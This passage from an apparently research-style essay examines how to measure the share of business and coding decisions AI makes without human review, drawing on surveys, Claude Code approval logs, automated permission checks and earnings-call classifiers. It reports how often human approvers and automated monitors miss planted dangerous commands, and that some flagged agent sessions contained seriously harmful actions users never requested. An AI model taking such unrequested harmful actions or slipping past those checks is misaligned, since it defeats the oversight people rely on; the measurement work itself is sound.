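Because of the new wording, the series can show a trend only from November 2025. Grundy and Breaux (2026), in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, put AI use at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. A working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, summarised by TechInformed, gives just over 21% for the second quarter. Poleg's chart of Census data to 9 August shows AI use ranging from about a fifth of the smallest employers to more than a third of the largest. Fortune (December 2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported Census figures showing that about a quarter of businesses used AI.

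Adoption has therefore risen by roughly seven percentage points in a year, as both competitive delegation and the cheaper-and-better explanation would predict.

### Why adoption is not delegation

An insurer where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot counts as an AI adopter, but its delegation share for claims may be zero. Another insurer might have a twenty-year-old program that pays every small claim automatically. Its managers may not think of the program as AI, so the insurer could answer "no" when asked whether it uses AI, even with a delegation share of 60%.

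Answers to the extra Census questions suggest that most adopters resemble the first insurer. Where workers use generative AI, Bonney and colleagues found that the most common uses are writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). All of these can inform a decision that a person still makes. Among firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% use it only to help people with tasks they already do.

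At most 34% of user firms have handed any existing task to AI, and 71% of those have replaced only a small number of tasks. If these shares apply to the 18% of American firms that use AI, at most about 6% of all American firms have replaced any tasks, and fewer than 2% have replaced more than a few. These figures do not measure delegation, because a person may still check the work that AI has taken over.

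The adoption figures are also a poor match for the automation rate α in *The AI Layoff Trap*, because α counts lost jobs. Executives put the average effect of AI on employment so far at about zero, and only 2% of firms in the Census data reported job cuts because of AI. Setting α to the 70% adoption rate would therefore greatly overstate job losses.

Questions about AI agents, which can plan and carry out several steps of work, come closer to measuring delegation. The consulting firm McKinsey asks about them in its yearly survey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were expanding their use of agents beyond pilots, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. These answers don't show which decisions the agents make or whether anyone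 checks those decisions before they take effect.

### Surveys that ask about human review

In July 2024, McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries and asked those whose organisations regularly used generative AI what share of the AI's output employees reviewed before it was used, for example by reading a chatbot's answer before a customer saw it. *The state of AI* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of the 830 people who gave an estimate.

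| Share of output reviewed before use | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 30% |
| 21–40% | 13% |
| 41–60% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 9% |
| 81–99% | 10% |
| 100% | 27% |

Taking the midpoint of each band gives an average review rate of about 55%. The bands are wide, so the true average of these answers could be anywhere from 48% to 62%. The average also counts every organisation equally, whether it produces a hundred AI texts a month or a million. If organisations that produce more check a smaller share, people reviewed less than 55% of all output. Respondents in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to say that employees checked everything.

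The published question about human review changed between 2025 and 2026, so the answers do not form a series. *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), which covers a survey from June and July 2025, reports whether organisations "have defined processes to determine how and when model outputs need human validation". In 2026 the statement was "We have determined how and when model outputs need a human in the loop". An insurer that checks every claim could agree with either statement, and so could one that has decided to check only claims above $50,000. If the second insurer raised that threshold and its review rate fell from 80% to 5%, its answer would stay the same.

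In its 2025 survey, McKinsey calls an organisation a high performer if its respondent credits AI with at least 5% of operating profit and describes its value as significant. Among high performers, 65% had defined processes for human validation, compared with 23% of the rest. This fits poorly with the idea that firms succeed with AI by abandoning oversight, although a firm with such processes may still check less than a firm without them. The survey included only 109 high performers, and the respondents themselves judged how much AI had contributed to profit.

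Other surveys measure opinions about review. In a 2026 poll of American adults by the company Connext Global, reported by HR Dive, 17% said workplace AI was reliable without human oversight, and nearly two-thirds expected human review of AI to increase. Competitive delegation predicts the opposite, but employers may be cutting review even if their workers think AI needs more of it.

### What managers can report reliably

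Executives are fairly good at reporting and forecasting quantities their firms record. Yotzov and colleagues checked a decade of answers from their American and British panels and found that executives' forecasts of sales and employment growth tracked actual growth a year later. Finance departments keep records of sales and employment, but few firms keep a comparable record of how often clerks read what they approve.

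Judgements about the effects of AI are less reliable. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 financial executives, who said on average that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025. When the researchers calculated the gain from the same executives' answers about revenue and employment, they got about 0.4% to 0.8%, depending on the sector. They suggest that some of the benefit had not yet reached revenue. That may be right, but the difference is a reason to ask for counts where possible.

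Answers also depend on the respondent's position in the firm. American executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 1.2% over three years, while American employees expected it to raise employment at theirs by 0.5%. Expectations can be very inaccurate. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year. In 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 14% reported a reduction.

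A survey could ask managers whether they automated because of their rivals, but the answers would need checking against behaviour. The Bureau of Economic Analysis paper found that early adopters' stated reasons for using AI did not consistently match later outcomes in their industries, according to TechInformed. Managers may also find it easier to say that they want better service than that they fear a competitor.

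The greatest risk in asking managers about review rates is that they will honestly report the wrong thing. For example, a Cigna manager who counted doctors' signatures could have reported a review rate of 100%, whether or not the doctors had read the files. Managers should know whether a policy requires review and roughly how many people do it, but they may never have observed whether those people read the files.

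### Questions for a repeated survey

A usable series needs a fixed set of decisions, a fixed period and a definition of checking that excludes mere signatures. For home insurers, three questions would be enough:

1. Last month, how many home insurance claims under $10,000 did your company decide, and in how many did software set an outcome that would stand unless a person changed it?
2. In how many of the cases where software set the outcome did a person open the file and check that outcome before it took effect? Do not count approvals of a list or batch without opening the files.
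3. In how many of the cases that a person checked did that person change or reject the outcome?

The first question measures the delegation share, the second the review rate, and the third the override rate. Surveys of other industries would need to ask about different decisions, such as small business loans or refund requests. The head of the claims department should answer instead of the chief executive, and should mark each number as a count from records or an estimate. A researcher could then compare some of the answers with usage logs.

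The sample needed to detect a change depends on how much review rates differ between firms. For two separate random samples of equal size, the usual formula is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Here n is the number of firms in each round, σ is the standard deviation of their review rates and δ is the change to be detected. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The midpoints of McKinsey's bands imply a standard deviation of about 37 percentage points. Detecting a change of five points would therefore take about 860 firms that use the software in each round.

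McKinsey's 830 answers were therefore almost enough. If McKinsey had repeated its question with a similar number of people, it could have detected a change of about 5.1 points, ignoring the effects of its weighting and of who chose to respond. The Census Bureau receives about 20,000 responses every two weeks. If 18% of them come from AI users, that is 3,600 firms, four times the number needed.

Surveying the same firms twice would require fewer firms, about 260 if firms' review rates in the two rounds had a correlation of 0.7. A panel would also let researchers separate changes within firms from selection effects, if they tracked the firms that left.

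Two other aims would require more firms. One is to estimate the share of all automated decisions that people check, which means weighting each firm by the number of decisions it makes. If a tenth of the firms made 90% of the decisions, the survey would need about 7,000 firms per round, because the estimate would depend mostly on a few large companies.

The other aim is to test whether competition makes review fall faster, by comparing the change in review among firms with many rivals to the change among firms with few. Detecting a five-point difference between those changes would take about 1,720 firms per group in each round, if each round used a new sample. A single Census supplement could supply that many AI users, but it would be much harder to find 1,720 monopolists, which would be the most informative comparison group under the layoff model.

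## Records of decisions made without human review

Software that makes decisions usually logs them, and some logs also record whether a person approved each one. Such a log comes closer than any survey to a time series of the review rate, because it covers every week and doesn't depend on a manager's memory.

Much of the published evidence comes from Claude Code, a program made by Anthropic. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the AI model Claude reads files, edits code and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, the program by default asked the user's permission before each action, which gave the user a chance to review it.

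### What the Claude Code logs show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counted the sessions in which users let Claude act without any manual approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of their sessions, and those with about 750 did it in over 40%. Since the review rate in these sessions is zero, the overall rate could be at most about 80% for new users and 60% for experienced ones if every session counts equally.

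Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic defines a turn as the part of a session from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

The study also found that the median turn length stayed at about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests the decline was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people came back from holiday with more narrowly defined tasks.

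The longest turns grew smoothly, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that people were also learning to trust the program or giving it more ambitious work. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since users may need weeks to find out what a new model can do, which would smooth out any jump. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of delegation, because a faster model does the same work in a shorter turn even if the user's supervision hasn't changed.

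### Experience is not calendar time

The rise in automatic approval from 20% to 40% is across users with different amounts of experience, so it does not show that automatic approval doubled over time. The overall rate could fall even while every user was using automatic approval more.

Suppose new users approve everything automatically in 20% of their sessions and experienced users do so in 40%. If experienced users account for 30% of sessions, the overall rate is 26%. If a wave of new users then reduces the experienced users' share to 15%, the overall rate falls to 23%. A chart of the overall rate over time would suggest that human review had increased, even though neither group's rate had changed.

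Differences between people could also explain part of the rise with experience. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the program from the start, while people who distrusted it may have given up long before their 750th session. Some new users may have wanted automatic approval all along and taken a while to change the default.

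A researcher could separate these explanations by following the same people over time and comparing users at the same stage in different months. If people on their 100th session used automatic approval more often in July than in January, experience could not be the reason, but better software might be. Evidence of competitive pressure would require information about the users' employers and their rivals, which the published figures don't include.

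Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An earlier internal study by Anthropic (2025) found that the number of actions Claude took before a person stepped in rose from about 10 to about 20 in six months. Because Claude was also making fewer mistakes, the cheaper-and-better explanation would predict this decline in intervention even at a company with no rivals.

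### Interruptions as a form of oversight

Users who approve each action seldom need to interrupt Claude because they can refuse permission, but users who have switched off permission requests can only step in while Claude is working or afterwards. Anthropic therefore interprets the two trends together as a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching and intervening.

The review rate excludes this kind of supervision because it covers only checks made before an action takes effect. Oversight can therefore be effective even as the review rate in these logs falls, as long as people are watching and can undo mistakes. That condition is easier to meet in programming than in many other fields. A programmer can test code and restore an earlier version, whereas an insurer that has wrongly refused a claim may not find out unless the customer complains.

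Only some interruptions are corrections. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help. If the same mix applied to experienced users, they would interrupt to correct Claude or add context in about 3% of their turns. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

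On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These pauses can bring a person back into a decision, but the AI chooses when to pause, and it may never ask if it is confidently wrong.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and manual checks found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. But a customer's staff may review the results later, in a system that Anthropic cannot see. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

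### How carefully people read the requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. The override rate was therefore 3%, which alone does not show whether users were reading the requests.

Anthropic tested whether people would reject a dangerous command when asked to approve it. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if the tester had approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it.

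People also became less attentive during a session. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while a log of approvals would have shown a 100% review rate throughout.

The result may not apply exactly to ordinary work. The testers used an environment built for the study, so they had none of their own files to lose and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it was about to replace manual approval with an automated check. But even if developers at work caught dangerous commands at four times this rate, they would still miss nearly half of them.

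The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. A plan arrives at a natural pause and concerns what the user wants, while permission requests can arrive by the dozen in the middle of a job. People may therefore review a few large decisions better than many small ones. However, nobody planted bad plans among the good ones, so the 39% doesn't measure how well users catch bad plans. Users may just have disagreed with plans more often than with commands.

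By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the program's command-line version had written a rule letting it run certain commands without asking permission, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. This share cannot be compared with the February study's 20–40% to find a trend, because that study counted sessions without any manual approval rather than how sessions started.

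### When software takes over the reviewing

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. The check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those that appear destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval.

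The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test, or 89%. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that the check was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% through.

Testers rejected only six commands that the automated check allowed, so using both would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. A company that already had the check would gain little from also paying people to approve requests in this way. Even a monopolist would therefore have a reason to drop manual approval.

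Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

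The new default creates a break in the review-rate series. Many users went from approving most actions to approving almost none within a few weeks, so a chart of human approvals would show a steep drop. The test results suggest that much less protection was lost than the chart would imply, and that total protection probably increased. A useful series would mark the date of the change, report human and automated checks separately, and record the stage at which people check. At Adobe and the robotics company Nuro, for instance, agents run with the automated check and engineers review the finished code.

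Anthropic's stated reasons for the change include fewer interruptions and more output. Among business customers, users of the automated check submitted about 25% more code changes, although more productive developers may have been quicker to adopt it. OpenAI's Codex, a rival program, also has an automated review mode. The two companies may have been responding to each other or to the same complaints from tired users, and the logs alone are not enough to tell which.

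### Later figures on who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and labeled each one as the user's or Claude's. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

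The delegation share was therefore about 30% for planning and 80% for execution. A combined figure would depend on how many decisions of each kind the classifier listed. With 10 planning decisions and 10 execution decisions, Claude would make 55% of the total. With 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, it would make 70%, even though its share of each kind had not changed.

The study covers only sessions in which a person exchanged messages with Claude. It excludes programs that run Claude automatically, which Anthropic describes as a substantial part of activity. People are probably least likely to review Claude's actions in these programs. If companies moved work from interactive sessions to automatic ones, delegation could rise quickly while the figures for interactive sessions stayed the same.

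Not all chat logs show growing delegation. The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index found that collaborative use, in which people learn, revise a draft or ask for feedback, had risen to just over half of conversations on Claude's website. Automated use still dominated among businesses that connected their own software to Claude. A researcher who had only the website data could have concluded that people were delegating less.

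Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude contributed more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) cites the company's stock-market filing, which put the figure at more than 90% by September.

The volume of code gives some indication of who checks it. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports a 45-fold increase since 2024 in the code each engineer at Anthropic contributed. If an engineer in 2024 spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code, reading 45 times as much at the same speed would take 45 hours a day. An engineer who did nothing else for eight hours could read about 18% of it.

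The calculation is rough, since some generated code needs little reading and engineers may have spent less than an hour on review in 2024. But unless they spent under 11 minutes a day, they could not now read everything with the same care, and must be reading less of the code, reading it faster or relying on something else. Anthropic has an automated reviewer for proposed changes to the codebase, which runs before they are merged. In a test on past changes, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's website. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot keep up with the code Claude writes.

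According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the work measured, so the 26% is not a share of unreviewed decisions. About 30,000 agents were working on the main internal platform at any one time. Software screened every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000.

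Anthropic counted more than a billion screening decisions that month, which implies more than 21,000 blocks, or about 700 a day. A modest team could review every block, but no team could read a billion decisions, so the quality of oversight depends mainly on what the screening misses. The number of blocks doesn't measure those misses, for the same reason that a low override rate doesn't.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the research and oversight figures as measures that other AI developers could also use, and announced plans to give several outside organisations access to the company's internal data. METR, an independent evaluator, later examined internal evidence about the speed of AI development for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the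 evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers could not check how it had reached them. A published review rate would be easier to trust if the evaluator could also release the counts behind it.

### Records from other fields

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state their reasons when they remove a post, limit its visibility or suspend an account. All but the smallest platforms must send these statements to a public database run by the European Commission. Each entry indicates whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or not automated. The largest platforms have contributed since September 2023, so researchers can calculate each platform's share of fully automated decisions by date.

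The companies fill in the entries themselves, and they do so inconsistently. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) examined 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found many inconsistencies between the entries and the platforms' own transparency reports, most of all at X, formerly Twitter. A sudden change in a platform's share of automated decisions could therefore reflect a change in how the platform fills in the form.

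The database also covers only decisions to restrict something, so it has no entry when software examines a post and leaves it up. This makes the automated share sensitive to events that have nothing to do with human review. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts in a week, 7,000 of them automatically. If a spam attack adds another 10,000 automatic removals the next week, the automated share rises from 70% to 85%, though moderators still decide 3,000 cases. The label "partly automated" could also describe either a moderator who studied a post or one who confirmed the software's suggestion in a second.

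American mortgage records come closer to providing an override rate. Since 2018, rules under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act have required many lenders to report which automated underwriting system they used, its recommendation and their own decision. A regulator can therefore count how often lenders departed from the recommendation. The public version of the data omits the recommendations, so outside researchers cannot make this count. The records also do not show whether anyone studied the application before following the software.

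Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to describe the algorithmic tools they use and how people oversee them. Such a register is useful for finding systems to study, but it cannot provide a delegation share. It lists tools without counting their decisions, so a tool gets one entry whether it handles ten cases a year or a million.

Insurers' internal records can reveal more than their published figures. Lemonade's 55% is only the share of decisions it delegated over a year, whereas the Cigna documents showed an average review time of 1.2 seconds, too short for doctors to have read the files. A regulator could ask every insurer for the time between opening a file and approving the decision. Very short times would reveal reviews in which nobody read the file, but long times would not prove that the reviewer had paid attention.

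### Building an index of unreviewed decisions

These records differ too much to combine into one series. A comparable index would need a list of decision types that stays the same from year to year, even if companies reorganise the work or rename their software. For each type, companies would report how many decisions took effect without a person checking them.

The index should also take account of what is at stake. Treating a $200 claim and a $50,000 claim as equal would let a large number of trivial decisions determine the result. If w is the value at stake in a type of decision, n the number of such decisions and u the share that nobody checks, the weighted unreviewed share is

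U = Σwnu / Σwn

The sums cover all types of decision. For example, an insurer might decide 1,000 claims a month. In the second year, it might stop checking most small claims and move some of its clerks to medium-sized ones.

| Type of claim | Average value | Claims per month | Unchecked, year 1 | Unchecked, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $200 | 800 | 200 | 600 |
| Medium | $2,000 | 150 | 60 | 20 |
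| Large | $50,000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| **Share of claims** | | | **26%** | **62%** |
| **Share of value** | | | **5.4%** | **5.4%** |

The unweighted share more than doubles, from 26% to 62%. The weighted share does not change, because unchecked claims are worth $160,000 out of a total of $2.96 million in both years. The unweighted share alone would suggest a rapid loss of human oversight, while the weighted share would suggest that the insurer had moved its reviewers to where they mattered more.

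The weighted share can hide small errors that recur. If the software misreads a common type of receipt, it may wrongly refuse hundreds of small claims, each of which carries little weight. Money is also a poor measure of some harms, such as delayed medical treatment. An index could use other weights for those decisions, provided that its designers chose the weights before seeing the results. They should also publish the unweighted share.

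New decisions need to be counted separately, because only the removal of existing reviewers bears directly on the prediction that competition leads firms to drop human review. Suppose the insurer also starts selling cover for delayed flights, and its software pays 1,000 of these small claims a month automatically. The unweighted share then rises from 62% to 81%, although no more of the original claims have lost their reviewer. Unchecked decisions are now up by 1,360 a month since the first year, and 1,000 of these are the new flight claims. The other 360 are the net increase among the original claims, where 400 small ones lost their reviewer and 40 medium ones gained one.

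The distinction between decisions taken over from people and decisions that would not otherwise have been made also matters in programming. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, and the company cites the work as an example of something that would not otherwise have happened. Counting those fixes as decisions taken over from people would exaggerate the shift from people to AI.

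Finally, planted errors would show how well the remaining reviews catch mistakes. Suppose the insurer's clerks catch 90% of planted errors in the first year and 60% in the second. In both years they check claims that make up 94.6% of the value. Multiplying that figure by the catch rate gives the share of the value for which the clerks would probably catch a similar real error. This share falls from 85% to 57%, even though the weighted unreviewed share and the insurer's review policy for large claims did not change.

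Measuring the share of errors that clerks catch requires planting enough of them. If clerks catch about half, 20 planted claims give a margin of error of roughly 22 percentage points, too wide to detect most changes. Planting 20 a month for a year reduces the margin to about six points. Clerks may read large claims more carefully than small ones, so large claims would need their own planted errors. The insurer would also have to withdraw each planted claim before paying it.

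## Company filings and earnings calls as a measure of delegation

Anthropic can count approvals because it makes the software that records them. Most companies keep such records private, but listed companies publish annual reports. Many also hold earnings calls, in which managers present results and answer questions from investment analysts. Every transcript has a date and a company name, so a researcher can see whether an insurer announced an automated claims system before or after its closest rival. Researchers can't make that comparison with the surveys and logs described above. However, transcripts include only what managers chose to say.

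### How text becomes data

Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, searched 340,361 earnings calls for signs of AI use and linked the results to the accounts of 13,331 listed firms from 2010 to 2025.

First, a program searched every sentence for 176 terms, including "machine learning" and the names of particular AI models. It kept 279,857 sentences from 53,172 calls, along with the sentences on either side of each one. A keyword screen like this lets through a lot of irrelevant text. For example, one sentence passed only because the company holding the call was named SES AI.

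Three people then independently labelled a random sample of 500 of these sentences and settled their disagreements together. They judged that 262 described genuine adoption. Rice and Guerrini used these labels to compare six OpenAI models, each with three sets of instructions, and chose GPT-4.1-mini. The model had to answer 1 if the company was currently using, piloting or investing in AI, and 0 if the sentence was general commentary or described distant plans. It also had to give a confidence score from 0 to 100.

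The model's labels matched the hand labels for 87.2% of the 500 sentences. Agreement was at least 94% where the model's confidence was highest, but only 71% for sentences with scores in the 70s. Agreement may be slightly lower on the rest of the calls, because the same 500 sentences were used to help select the model.

The last step turned sentences into a record for each firm and quarter. A quarter counted as positive if at least one sentence in it was positive. A firm became an adopter once it had two positive quarters in a row, and it remained one from then on. This rule excludes firms that mentioned AI once because an analyst had asked about it. In all, 2,756 firms became adopters.

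### Results before and after late 2022

Adopters were larger than other firms before adopting AI, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Rice and Guerrini paired each adopter with a firm that had never had a positive quarter, was in the same broad sector, and had similar size, profitability and recent growth. They found 1,296 pairs. They measured how the gap between adopters and their partners changed over roughly three years after adoption, separating the quarters before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 from those after it. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

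| Outcome | Before the fourth quarter of 2022 | From the fourth quarter of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in employment | −0.34 (0.42) | −0.69 (0.30) |
| Yearly growth in revenue | −1.75 (0.70) | +0.73 (0.84) |
| Yearly growth in revenue per employee | −1.44 (0.64) | +1.59 (0.87) |
| Profit margin before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation | −0.43 (1.26) | +2.17 (1.17) |

Rice and Guerrini interpret the figures to mean that early adopters paid for AI without cutting staff, and that generative AI later began to replace labour. The figures support a change in productivity better than a change in hiring. The employment estimates for the two periods differ by 0.35 points, with a standard error of about 0.52 if the estimates are roughly independent, so the difference could easily be chance. The estimates for revenue per employee differ by 3.0 points, with a standard error of about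 1.1.

The adopters' higher profit margins are compatible with the layoff model, which warns that mass automation could lower profits. In that model, the spending lost to layoffs hurts every firm in the market, so comparing adopters with non-adopters would cancel out the effect. Margins in the later period had also started to diverge before the firms adopted AI.

Rice and Guerrini list several caveats. A mention of AI is a signal from managers and does not prove adoption. A firm might have started talking about AI while carrying out a restructuring it had already planned. Interest rates rose after 2022 and technology companies cut costs, which could have slowed hiring regardless of AI. Leaving out American technology firms reduced the employment effect for the whole period from −0.95 to −0.76 points. The results also don't cover small private companies.

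### Using AI and removing review

The classifier detects AI use, which its instructions define broadly enough to include pilots, investment and hiring for AI projects. In sentences that counted as adoption, the freight company XPO described new AI models for routing goods, and the healthcare company Hinge Health said it was measuring how many of its engineers used AI tools. Neither sentence shows whether anyone checks the AI's output, so an adopter in this data, as in the surveys, may not have delegated any decisions.

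Some of the sentences describe other companies' decisions. Concentrix, which runs customer service for other businesses, described an AI assistant that its clients could use either to automate work fully or to help their staff. The sentence counts as adoption by Concentrix, although any delegation would happen at its clients. Rice and Guerrini also ran a second classifier to separate AI in products from AI in internal operations. It was right about 68% of the time, and the hand-labelled set contained only 24 purely internal examples.

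A classifier for delegation would need different labels. The sentences in this table are invented.

| Label | Sample sentence | What it would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| **AI suggests** | "Our AI tool recommends a payment for each claim, and a clerk decides what to pay." | No delegation |
| **AI acts after approval** | "The AI system settles a claim as soon as a clerk approves its decision." | Delegation with review |
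| **AI acts alone** | "Our system now pays claims under $5,000 without anyone checking them first." | Delegation without review |
| **Unclear** | "We have rolled out AI across our claims business." | Nothing about delegation |

The first two labels would be hard to tell apart, since a clerk who decides based on a recommendation may do the same work as one who approves a decision. The distinction between the second and third labels matters more for competitive delegation. The third label would also cover new decisions that nobody ever checked, so the classifier would have to record which decision the sentence concerns, whose decision it is and whether a person used to check it.

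The keyword screen would also have to change. Rice and Guerrini's screen would discard the sample sentence for "AI acts alone" because it contains no AI term. A screen for delegation should also search for phrases such as "automatically" and "without manual review", and its list would need regular updates because the terms companies use change quickly. Axios' *AI terms skyrocket in company earnings calls* (2025) reported that mentions of "digital labor", "AI agents" and similar terms had risen by 779% in a year.

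### Attempts to label autonomy

In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) came closest to labelling delegation in company reports. They used a language model to classify 24,189 passages about AI from 9,821 annual reports by British listed companies. Where a passage described adoption, the model scored it from 0 to 3 for "agentic" AI, which they defined as systems that carry out tasks on their own with limited human oversight. In the model's instructions, an example describing AI agents that fully automate claims processing gets the top score.

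Jaworski and Sutton calculated these scores but did not analyse them, and they warn that nobody has checked their accuracy. The scoring instructions require a 0 for AI assistants such as Microsoft Copilot, but give a Copilot example a 1. They also give a self-driving vehicle a 2, although a company that operates one may not have stopped reviewing any decision it used to check. Even the simpler label for adoption was often wrong. It caught 97% of the passages that described adoption, but only 57% of the passages it flagged described adoption.

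A useful next step would be to read all the passages with high agentic scores and count how many describe a decision that nobody checks. This would take little work, since every passage has been published with its labels. The risk labels are less promising, because none of the ten categories covers a lack of human review.

*You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) used a more detailed scheme to sort software developers' answers about how much autonomy they would give AI. Its levels include suggestion, approval before the AI's work takes effect, a veto afterwards, monitoring only and no human control. Three language models from different companies applied the rules independently. The distinction between approval and a veto is worth copying, since only approval beforehand counts towards the review rate. The scheme may work less well on annual reports, which are not written to answer a question about autonomy.

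Other studies of company text use labels that do not measure delegation. *Verba volant, transcripta manent* (Ca' Zorzi, Manu and Lopardo) classifies what managers say about generative AI as opportunity, adoption or risk. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) separates AI in current use from plans, pilots and general remarks in the filings of large American companies. Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, the number of AI passages per filing rose 6.3-fold, but the number describing AI in current use rose only 3.3-fold. Counting every mention would therefore have overstated the growth in reported use, and reports of AI acting alone could follow yet another trend.

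Company language may be getting more specific. According to Axios' *Corporate AI adoption is getting real* (2026), a quarter of S&P 500 companies cited at least one measurable effect of AI in the first three months of 2026, up from 13% a year earlier. But a company can report how much money its AI saves without mentioning who checks the AI. More detailed labels also don't guarantee a better measure. *What Corporate AI Text Measures* found that a scheme with several states fitted the firms used to build it better than keyword counts did, but predicted other firms no better.

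### What a 90% accurate classifier would find

Unreviewed delegation is probably much rarer than AI use, and classifiers tend to overcount rare things. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 firms let AI act without review, and that a classifier is right 90% of the time both for these firms and for the rest. It correctly flags 45 of the 50, but it also wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. It therefore flags 140 firms, or 14%, when the true figure is 5%, and fewer than a third of the flagged firms let AI act without review.

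If the classifier's error rates are known, the true share p can be recovered from the share of firms it flags, q:

p = (q + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Here a is the fraction of delegating firms that the classifier flags, and b is the fraction of other firms that it does not flag. In the example, p = (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.05, which is the true share.

Uncorrected figures would also understate a trend. If the true share doubled from 5% to 10%, the flagged share would rise from 14% to 18%, an increase of less than a third.

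The formula is only as accurate as the estimates of a and b. If researchers checked 500 non-delegating firms by hand and found that the classifier had classified about 90% of them correctly, the margin of error on b would be about 2.6 percentage points. The corrected share could then be anywhere from about 2% to 8%, even if a were known exactly. A random sample may also contain too few relevant cases to estimate a well. If only 1% of sentences describe AI acting alone, a random sample of 500 would contain about five of them. Researchers would need to oversample likely cases and then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

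Karasan's study shows that the measured share can also be too low. The language model flagged 11.6% of passages as describing AI in current use. It had found only 56.6% of the passages that did, but it had correctly left 97.3% of the others unflagged. With these values, the formula gives a true share of 16.5%.

Karasan reached the same figure by a more flexible method. The method starts with the model's own count and adjusts it using 1,000 passages that a person had checked, most of them drawn at random with known probabilities. If the person checked one passage in 30 from a group, each mistake found there counts as 30. The model does not have to be equally accurate for every year or type of company, provided that each group has enough checked passages.

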